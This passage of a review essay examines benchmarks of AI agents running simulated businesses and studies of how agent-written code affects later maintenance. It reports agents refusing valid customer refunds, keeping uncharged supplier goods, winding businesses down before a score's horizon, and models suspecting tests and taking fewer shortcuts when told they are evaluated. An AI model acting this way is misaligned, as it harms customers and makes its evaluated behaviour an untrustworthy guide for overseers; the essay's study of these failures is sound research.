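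The evidence on restocking is stronger because the researchers could test what would have happened otherwise. They looked for weeks in which a product was out of stock for at least a quarter of opening hours and the agent wrote in its notes that it needed more. GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in only 3 of 26 such cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in only 5 of 24. After seven days without broccoli, for example, Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and it ran out on nine of the next ten days.

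An agent might have had a good reason to ignore its own note, such as a shortage of cash. The researchers replayed these cases to check. The simulator can restore any past morning exactly, along with the random events that follow it, so the researchers could place the orders the agent had noted and compare the two outcomes. Placing the orders raised the quarter's value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A reference buyer in the simulation makes a profit of about 3% of sales after overheads, so the missed gain was large.

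The agents were generally too cautious. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent wrote down a numerical demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. All nine models bought 5% to 42% less produce than a simple fixed rule would have, and the runs that bought less tended to earn less. The habit may persist because buying too little keeps visible waste down, while the lost sales never enter the records, but the models' explanations don't show whether this is the reason. In 91 cases, Sol's or Astra's notebook gave a reason for holding back that the reasoning summary with the model's answer didn't mention.

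### Simple rules as a yardstick

Some businesses are easier than others, so profit alone is a poor measure of an agent's skill. The Fixed Buying Rule in SMB Bench estimates demand from the past 14 days, orders from the cheapest supplier and keeps a stock buffer of a day and a half. It uses no notes and never changes, and earns $6,412 a quarter on average. A scripted expert, which covers all accounts from the start and combines orders to save on delivery fees, earns $10,795. A planner with perfect foresight earns $16,923.

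Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule on average, and none came within $3,000 of the scripted expert. The table gives average profit per quarter for those three, the rule and two of the other models.

| Buyer | All 18 tasks | Normal (6 tasks) | With delayed effects (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
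| Fixed Buying Rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

The last column matters most for delayed costs. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the rule came almost entirely from the normal quarters, and it was only $48 ahead in the other quarters. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters, so it would have looked like a competent buyer in a test without delayed effects. When results are adjusted for the size of each business, only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon have a statistically clear lead over the rule in the 12 harder tasks.

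In CEO-Bench, which appeared in June 2026, three of 16 models finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A fixed strategy ended with more than any of them, $15.8 million. It sets its prices once, spends steadily on one group of customers and adjusts only its computing capacity and support budget.

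That strategy had two advantages, however. Chen and colleagues picked it as the best of 24 versions they tried in the same simulated market that the models faced. It also advertises in whichever channel the simulator's table lists as most effective, while the agents had to work out the best channel from their sales data. The Fixed Buying Rule uses only records that the agents can also read, so the agents' loss to it is more worrying.

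*Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra, which led the leaderboard in September 2026, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that. The $63,000 estimate doesn't come with a record of anyone earning that much.

### What counts on the last day

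However long the run, an agent can still push costs past its end. The designer's remedy is a terminal value, added to the change in cash:

Score = C(H) − C(0) + V(H)

C(0) is the cash at the start, and C(H) is the cash on the last day, H. V(H) is the estimated value of everything else the business has on that day, such as stock and loyal customers, minus what it owes. If V were exact, the score would rank runs by all the money they would ever make. If V can be wrong by up to ε for any run, the score can put two runs in the wrong order only when their true totals differ by less than 2ε. CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 set V to zero, so their ε is as large as the value of the business apart from its cash.

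To estimate V, SMB Bench counts stock as an asset if projected demand can use it up before it spoils, and writes off the rest. It also sets aside money for pending refunds and claims. If short deliveries have led the accounts to order less, it deducts 30% of the price of 28 days' worth of the missing orders.

Suppose a shop enters its last 30 days with $5,000 of stock. It sells $1,000 of goods a day and keeps 30% ($300) after paying for them. It also spends $100 a day on service that keeps its customers loyal. An agent running the shop can carry on and replace what it sells, or it can cut the service and sell off the stock without replacing it. Suppose that under the second option sales fall steadily to $600 a day by the end. The daily margin then falls from $300 to $180 and averages $240.

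| | Carry on | Run down |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over 30 days | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Spending on service | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Cash from selling off stock | $0 | $5,000 |
| **Score on cash alone** | **$6,000** | **$12,200** |
| Stock left at the end | $5,000 | $0 |
| Reserve for lost demand (28 × $120) | $0 | −$3,360 |
| **Score with closing accounts** | **$11,000** | **$8,840** |

Counting only cash, running the shop down comes out $6,200 ahead. Of that, $5,000 is harmless because it is just stock turned into money. The other $1,200 comes from neglecting customers, which leaves the shop earning $120 a day less, so the lost earnings cancel that gain ten days after the run ends. Any reserve longer than ten days would therefore make carrying on the better choice here, and with the 28-day reserve it comes out $2,160 ahead.

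A reserve of 28 days can still be far too small. If the customers stayed away for a year, the loss would be 13 times as large. An agent could also still gain from neglect where the saving is bigger or the damage builds more slowly. A tester with a simulator can instead let a fixed rule run the business for several more months after the agent stops and count what the business earns.

Some behaviour in published runs resembles the example. Two of the three successful companies in CEO-Bench lost all their customers before the end. GPT-5.6 Sol's company grew fastest, but its customer base had shrunk to nothing by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8's company had no customers left by the middle of its run, after what Chen and colleagues describe as a turn towards harvesting. Neither company was worth much beyond its cash, yet each scored the same as a thriving company with the same cash balance would have.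 Claude Fable 5's company still had about 7,000 subscribers near the end, but the model's plan for the last five weeks cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000.

These runs don't prove that the scoring caused the decline. Competitors in CEO-Bench keep raising customers' expectations, so winding down may have been a sensible response to a worsening market. Two of the companies also emptied out long before the final month. Winding down may even have been a mistake by the test's own measure, since the fixed strategy kept spending on its product and ended with more cash. A direct test would run the same agent twice from the same day, once scored only on cash and once with a sale of the company at a price that depended on its customers. If the agent cut spending only in the first case, its behavior would resemble that of some models in the last round of a repeated game.

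Closing accounts can affect what an agent orders in the last few days. In a run that Bansal and colleagues used to train a model, the agent ordered almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days. An $808 write-off for unsaleable stock accounts for most of the drop from its operating gain of $7,135 to its final score of $6,276. The trained model later planned to order nothing on day 89, noting that later deliveries would be worthless at the close. A real wholesaler doing this would open the next morning with less stock. The reserve would not account for that, because it covers orders already lost through earlier short deliveries.

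### Refunds that agents withheld

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500, runs a simulated business for a year, and is told that only the final bank balance counts. In Andon Labs' results from September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, second to GPT-6 Astra, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge for.

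Earlier Claude models did the same. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes Claude Opus 4.6 avoiding refunds while leading the benchmark. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 ignored refunds while setting a record on it.

A refund lowers the balance at once. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the things that determine sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If a refused customer is as likely to buy again as any other, refusing every refund is the best policy under this score from the first day to the last. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of horizon myopia; they show agents following a score that leaves out a cost to someone else.

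A real company would bear part of that cost later, as customers disputed card payments, complained to regulators or bought their drinks elsewhere. Customers would bear the rest, even in a longer simulation. SMB Bench's set-aside for pending refunds would account for some of the cost, because an agent could no longer improve its score by leaving a valid claim unpaid on the last day.

### Invented rules and suspicious models

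All of these results depend on cause-and-effect rules that the designers chose. Bansal and colleagues fitted shoppers' demand to public data and consulted wholesalers, but they set how strongly restaurants react to short deliveries themselves. If the restaurants reacted less strongly, cover would be worth less and the models that neglected it would look better. Likewise, the replays show only that restocking would have paid in this simulated market.

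SMB Bench screened 42 candidate tasks and kept a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of normal revenue in four or more of the six businesses. Four kinds of effect failed, including walk-in shoppers' reaction to empty shelves, which cost a median of 0.06%. This screening makes the test sensitive, but it also means that the share of tasks with a costly delayed effect doesn't show how common such effects are in real companies.

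CEO-Bench represents product quality as a number and leaves out compliance and security, where the effects of neglect often appear late. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier may reward promises a real one would ignore.

The software around a model also affects its results. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside commercial coding tools instead of their own minimal program, both models took fewer actions per day and earned less. In SMB Bench, Gemini 4 Argon went 40 or more days without saving a note in 15 of its 54 runs, often because it tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once and exceeded the size limit. A deployer whose system stores notes differently might get different results from the same model.

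Newer models may also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on an Andon Labs post, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was being tested. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and ranked 12th.

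Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts agents to take shortcuts and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took shortcuts in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company did not report the size or direction of the effect, so nobody can correct a simulated score for it.

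Tests with real businesses avoid both invented rules and the suspicion that the customers are fake, but they run in real time. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five companies with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money when the test ended. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per company. It had spent $65 on advertising for each and sold nothing. An agent that had spent heavily to find customers would have had the bills after 77 hours but few of the resulting sales, so ranking by profit favoured the agent that did the least.

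## Testing what agent-written code costs the next change

Software projects record every change to their code, so researchers studying how much work an agent's code creates later can take a real next task from a project's history, and often the tests to grade it. They don't have to invent the rules, as the designers of a simulated business do, but they still have to decide which code the agent should start that task from.

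SWE-bench and most similar benchmarks start every task from code that the project's developers wrote. They test the agent's patch and then discard it, so the agent never has to build on that patch in a later task.

Some benchmarks instead have an agent build on its own code through a series of tasks. The agent then has to work with the results of its earlier decisions, but its score also depends on how hard each task is. The table shows the share of tasks that Mini-SWE-Agent, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, solved in 100 such series.

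| Starting code | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' | 48% | 46% | 63% |
| The agent's own | 49% | 45% | 51% |

The agent did 12 points worse on the third tasks when it started from its own code. The bottom row alone doesn't show this harm from its earlier changes, because the agent did slightly better there on the third task than on the first. The top row shows that the third tasks were easier.

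### The same task from two starting points

These figures come from an experiment designed to separate the effects of debt from those of difficulty. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* For each change, the agent gets a short instruction, typically 24 words long, and never sees the tests used to judge whether it succeeded. The benchmark uses the developers' own tests for 192 of the 300 changes. The researchers wrote tests for the other 108 from the instructions alone.

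Before running any agent, the researchers replayed the developers' three patches in order. They kept a sequence only if the tests for each patch still passed after the later patches were applied, apart from a few tests that a later patch had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the cause is the agent's code, not a conflict in the project's history.

The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The model, instruction, tests and limits stay the same. Each task opens a new session, so only the code carries over. If Y is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, the effect of the agent's own history is

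Δ = average of (Y from its own code − Y from the developers' code)

A negative Δ is a cost. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of runs. Neither model is among today's strongest.

### Inherited test failures

Agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

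The loss rises to 14.0 points if the agent must also leave all earlier tests passing. When agents succeeded in both runs, they used only about 3% more tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, on their own code.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests when the new task began.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | New task solved and earlier tests passing, from developers' code | The same, from own code | Change in new tasks solved, ignoring earlier tests |
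|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

Nearly all of the loss comes from code that had failed an earlier test. The 1.9% overstates the damage, because an agent that inherits a failure can meet this standard only by also fixing a fault nobody told it about. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence that inherited failures make new work harder.

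One case involves python_unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines, which removed the line endings. Its version failed the hidden tests.

The second task was to let another part of the library accept strings as well. Starting from the developers' code, the agent wrapped the string and passed. But when it started from its own code, it found the line-splitting function it had written earlier, copied the method and failed again, leaving the same fault in two places.

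This fault existed when the first task ended, and a better test at that point would have caught it. The same is true of many inherited failures, which means that much of the measured debt is unfinished work. For a second task, inheriting a failure means that the agent failed the first one, which happened 57% of the time. In 28% of all cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

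In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or functions that the tests could not call as expected. An agent might have written working code under a different name. But where the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, the agents' solve rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower, so naming can't explain the whole loss.

Patch A, the quick fix that needs repair months later, passed its tests, so it is more like the code in the table's second row. In that row, the agent's own code was as good a starting point as the developers'. Pan and colleagues removed tasks that an earlier change had already solved, and a few that they couldn't check. They then found a 2.7-point difference in favour of the agents' own code (interval −0.5 to 6.1). On the new task alone, the difference was 1.1 points against it (interval −3.8 to 1.6), so a small disadvantage remains possible.

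The tasks in the second row were also easier, since agents solved far more of them even when starting from the developers' code. Each pair uses the same task, so the comparison within the row is fair, but it provides little evidence about code that passes its tests in projects that agents find hard.

### Code that passes its tests and still causes failures

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found that agent-written code made the next change harder even when it passed its tests. The paper's framework, CodeThread, deletes the contents of some functions in a real project and has an agent write them again. It keeps the new version only if the existing tests pass and the tests for the next task still fail. An agent then attempts that next task starting from the rewritten code and, separately, from the human original.

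The experiment tested four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on four benchmarks. Of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 did worse on agent-written code, three did better and one showed no difference. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks often involve changes to several files. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

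The researchers then examined 405 cases in which only one of the two starting points, the human's code or the agent's, led to success. Differences in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which one it would be, but differences in complexity and length did not. If the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors differently from the human's, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty one.

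These differences resemble inherited test failures that nobody has written a test for yet. SWE-Maintain has a similar case in parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for automatic jobs. An agent had to make the code work with Python 3. The developers defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code that the project added later relied on the missing names, and on the third task the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests, with an error unrelated to what the agent had been asked to do.

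But CodeThread may overstate the gap. It discards any rewritten version that already solves the next task, and some of those would have been excellent starting points. The models may also have seen the original human code during training. Each combination ran only once per task, without a comparison like SWE-Maintain's first task to show how much results vary by chance. The two experiments give conflicting results on whether code that passes its tests can still make the next task harder, but neither traces the failures to untidy code. In SWE-Maintain, most of the loss came from code that already failed earlier tests. In CodeThread, the clearest clue in the code was a change in behaviour that the tests had missed.

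Untidy code might still make work less efficient. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on 33 tasks across six pairs of clean and less clean code. Cleaner code didn't change whether the agent finished a task, but the agent worked more efficiently.

### Code that worsens as agents extend it

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measure the code itself. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents write 36 programs from scratch and then extend each one through three to eight rounds of new requirements, for 196 rounds in all. One program, for example, searches source code. It begins with Python files only and must later handle other languages and more complicated patterns. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the program's structure and must build on it in later rounds.

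One of the two quality measures is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For each function,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each added condition raises it. Erosion is the share of total function mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, and one 100-line function with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 200. Erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If someone split the large function into several with a complexity below 10, erosion would fall to zero, although the program would do the same thing.

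Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. Across all rounds, the agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly. The rates of increase are hard to compare because each benchmark round adds a substantial feature, while a human commit may change very little.

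No agent completed any of the 36 programs. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests, old and new, in 14.8% of rounds. It passed the tests for the new requirements in 28.1% of rounds, but in nearly half of those rounds the program failed tests for earlier requirements.

The share of rounds in which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the programs grew. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the later rounds from better code, so it is unknown how much of the fall is due to code erosion rather than harder requirements.

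In their experiment with prompts, telling GPT 5.5 which bad habits to avoid cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. Yet the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This suggests that cleaner code, by this measure, didn't make the later rounds easier, or at least not by enough to offset any harm from the prompt itself. In most cases the code started out cleaner but still worsened from round to round.

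*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cause regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail, over a long series of changes. Each of the 100 tasks starts from a real project's code and targets a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

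The benchmark's main score gives more weight to later rounds, the opposite of discounting:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ·a(i) / Σ γⁱ, with γ at least 1

Here a(i) is the progress towards the target after round i. It is 1 when the code passes as many tests as the later version, 0 when there is no net progress, and negative when the code passes fewer tests than at the start. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 and then 0.3 over two rounds, while another scores 0.3 and then 0.6. Both get 0.45 if γ is 1. If γ is 2, the first gets 0.40 and the second gets 0.50.

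The current results cover 20 models. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same developer, and those released in 2026 improved the most. But most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. These results may overstate the problem because the instructions forbid agents to run the project's tests. In ordinary use, an agent can usually run them and fix what it broke before submitting its work.

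Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with the developers' on the SWE-CI tasks that the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks naming, line length and similar conventions. All 20 did worse on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account, although their patches were shorter. A short patch can worsen the structure if it adds another condition to a function that is already complicated.

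*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, May 2026) examined code smells, which are patterns that suggest a design problem but don't necessarily cause a fault. The researchers had MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, build five applications from prompts at four levels of detail. The number of architectural smells, such as badly arranged dependencies between parts of a program, correlated strongly with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94).

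The evidence is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they call this a law by which quality falls as volume grows. A longer program has more places for a smell to occur, so the count would rise with length even if the quality of each line stayed the same. The audit compared only 20 programs, none written by people. It also found that more detailed prompts made no difference, but the added detail mostly described new features. In SlopCodeBench, prompts that asked directly for better code did improve it.

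### When other people extend the code

In all of these experiments, an agent makes the next change. The best evidence on people who take over the code predates coding agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants extended that code without AI, each working on a randomly assigned AI-assisted or unassisted version.

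The second group took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. Scores for code quality were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10. Some code smells differed, though not all in the same direction. Overly complex functions got worse in 55% of the submissions that built on AI-assisted code and in 31% of the others, and new overcomplicated conditions appeared in 18% and 3%, respectively. Overuse of basic data types, such as plain numbers and text, appeared in 8% of the submissions that built on AI-assisted code and in 26% of the others.

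The experiment could easily have missed a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they had only 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%. Only a third of the people assigned to that phase submitted a working solution, so the times leave out anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing. Many participants also took breaks and had to estimate their own working time.

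The assistants were mostly tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and a person stayed in charge of the code and could reject a poor suggestion or reorganise the result before anyone else saw it. The experiment is therefore a historical baseline for assisted programming. It can't show whether people can easily take over code that an agent wrote alone, especially if they are out of practice because they leave such work to agents.

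### Why the measures disagree

Complexity and code smells increase in agent-written code, yet the next worker to change it often does as well as before. Both findings can be true because code quality and the next worker's performance are separate measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, duplication and smells | The structure of the code | Wrong behaviour; whether anyone is slowed by the structure |
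| Earlier tests | Behaviour that a change broke or never delivered | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Success on the same next task from two starting points | Whether the inherited code makes that task fail | Extra effort on tasks that still succeed; later tasks |
| Time or tokens spent on the next task | Extra effort | Workers who failed or gave up |

A badly structured function makes the next worker's job harder only if the next task involves it. SWE-Maintain offers some direct evidence on this. For code that had passed all earlier tests, Pan and colleagues checked whether the size, complexity or reach of the agent's previous change predicted failure on the next task. None of the six properties they measured did, though they had only 36 such failures. An earlier change helped when it had already touched the functions the next task needed.

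Tests on small projects probably understate how much harder agent-written code makes the next change. The typical project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, so an agent can read all of it before changing anything and easily find duplicated code or a function in an odd place. In a project with a million lines, an agent or a person has to rely on the structure to know where to look, so a misleading structure could make changes far harder. CodeThread's largest drop came from a benchmark drawn from professional code, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

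Short sequences can also miss extra work that adds up over the life of the code. Suppose that each extra failure caused by a patch like A takes 12 hours to fix. SWE-Maintain's best estimate for code that passed its tests was a loss of 1.1 points on the new task, or about 0.13 hours per later change. At that rate, it would take 23 later changes to recover the 3 extra hours spent on patch B. If the true loss were 3.8 points, the worst case within the interval, it would take seven. SWE-Maintain stops after two later changes, while real projects may build on the same code hundreds of times.

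## Following agent-written code in real projects

Public software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can follow agent-written code for months after the merge, as work on the project continues. They identify the agents' changes and look for problems in them. They then track each problem through later versions until someone removes it or the study ends, and record who removed it.

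Researchers identify agents' changes by traces such as a bot account or a commit message that names the agent as co-author, but these traces are imperfect. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged contributions that a public dataset attributes to agents. An agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67% of them, both an agent and a person in 22%, and a person alone in 6%. Agent-written code that is wrongly attributed to people is harder to find, because a developer who pastes it in under their own name leaves no trace.

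Many researchers find problems through static analysis, in which a program checks code for known bad patterns without running it. Others look for later fixes to the code. Static analysis covers every commit but flags many trivial problems, whereas a fix shows that someone thought the problem was worth the work.

### Problems that are still young

Some problems are still open when a study ends. Statisticians call their records censored, because researchers know only that each problem lasted at least as long as they watched it. Suppose agents introduced 100 problems into a group of projects, 40 of them three months before the end of a study, 30 six months before and 30 nine months before. By the end, the projects have fixed 46, so 54% remain. But 28 of those 54 problems are only three months old, and the projects may well fix many of them later.

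| Months since the problem appeared | Open at the start | Fixed | Still open when the study ended | Share lasting through the period | Share lasting from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100 | 30 | 28 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 to 6 | 42 | 14 | 14 | 67% | 47% |
| 6 to 9 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 86% | 40% |

The last column gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes each period separately and counts only the problems researchers could still watch. They could watch 42 problems beyond three months, and 28 of those lasted to six months, so the chance of lasting six months is 0.70 × 28/42, or 47%. The chance of lasting nine months is 40%, below the 54% in the simple count.

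The estimate assumes that projects will fix the newest problems as quickly as they fixed older ones at the same age. This assumption is shaky for agent-written code because a different model may have written the newest code.

Faults that nobody has noticed yet bias the results the other way, because code merged last week has had almost no time to fail and so looks healthier than it is. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) dealt with this by counting only merges with a full 30 days of later history, which cut their sample of agents' contributions from 6,774 to 4,505.

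### What agents leave in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, in 6,299 projects. They attributed an issue to the tool only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues. Code smells made up 89.3%, faults that can make a program fail 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%.

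Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those that did introduced 17.5 each on average, so the large total is a poor guide to a typical change. The share of commits that introduced issues ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though the tools may have worked on different kinds of tasks.

Some of the faults were plain mistakes. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin passed a variable that didn't exist, and the mistake was fixed 42 days later. Running the affected line once would have exposed either mistake.

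The tools' commits also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced. But they introduced about three security issues for every two they removed.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue they could track was still present in the project's latest version.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
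| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The youngest issues were no more likely to be present than the oldest, even though more than half of the issues were under three months old and censoring should therefore have inflated the overall figure. Most issues may disappear within weeks while the rest stay for a long time. Alternatively, the age groups may differ because both the tools and the projects using them changed during those months. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers checked each issue only once and did not record when it was removed.

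The researchers counted an issue as resolved even if the project had deleted or rewritten the whole file, so disappearance doesn't always mean repair. They also scanned every branch of each project, so some of the code may never have reached the main version. Two of them checked 99 issues by hand and found that the program had correctly labelled about 85% as present or gone, so the survival rate could be off by several percentage points.

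The greater difficulty is that there is no human survival rate to compare with the 22.7%. That figure would be alarming if 10% of the issues introduced by people survived, and reassuring if 40% did. Liu and colleagues chose not to give a human figure because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would contain some AI-written code.

One way around this is to use code from before agents existed. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to take problems that developers solved before 2021, restore each project to just before the fix, have agents solve the same problems, and compare the two solutions using static analysis. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the design in advance, and has no results yet. One limitation of the design is that the models may have seen the original fixes in training.

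### The same measure for people's code

Rahman and colleagues compared code written by agents and people within the same projects, accepting that some of it was mislabelled. They followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's had been changed or deleted, with every contribution weighted equally. Among surviving lines of the same age in the same project, agents' lines were changed or deleted at a rate about 17% lower than people's (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93).

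The choice of weighting affects the result. Rahman and colleagues give the example of 100 contributions, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions. When they weighted every line equally in their own data, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the agents' advantage was no longer clear. Agents' lines did not change sooner than people's under either weighting, contrary to what the idea of disposable agent code would predict.

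However, a line of code may survive because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. If agents' code had more hidden faults, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the commits that eventually change it. The share was 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's, but this difference is too small to show whether agents' code has more hidden faults.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes that touched the same file within 30 days of a merge, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each one repaired the merged change. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes it accepted and found that about 90% were genuine. Over the same months, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same project, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

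Agents' merges need fixing more often, but their lines of code last at least as long. These results are compatible because a fix may alter one line out of hundreds, and most changes to code are not fixes. The number of fixes is the better guide to delayed costs. By that measure, agents' merges need a little over one extra fix per hundred.

These counts are also relevant to patch A, the quick fix that is the better choice only if it has less than a one-in-four chance of needing 12 hours of repair on day 120. In the full sample of agents' merges, 4.5% needed a fix within 30 days. The share rises to only 22.9% if every later fix to the same file is counted, related or not.

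These figures favour patch A less than they seem to. The average covers careful patches as well as hasty ones, the observation window closes 90 days before the repair is due, and the search could not detect a repair made in a different file. Nobody measured how long the fixes took. The figures do show that most agent merges do not lead to a quick repair.

Commit counts can help a deployer decide which merges to check. Among merges of similar size in the same project, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, which can help in setting the length of a software warranty.

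### Who makes the repair

The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 fixes to agents' merged changes. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. Three agents had at least 40 fixes to their merged changes. People opened 5.0% of these fixes for GitHub Copilot, 23.9% for Devin and 38.4% for OpenAI's Codex.

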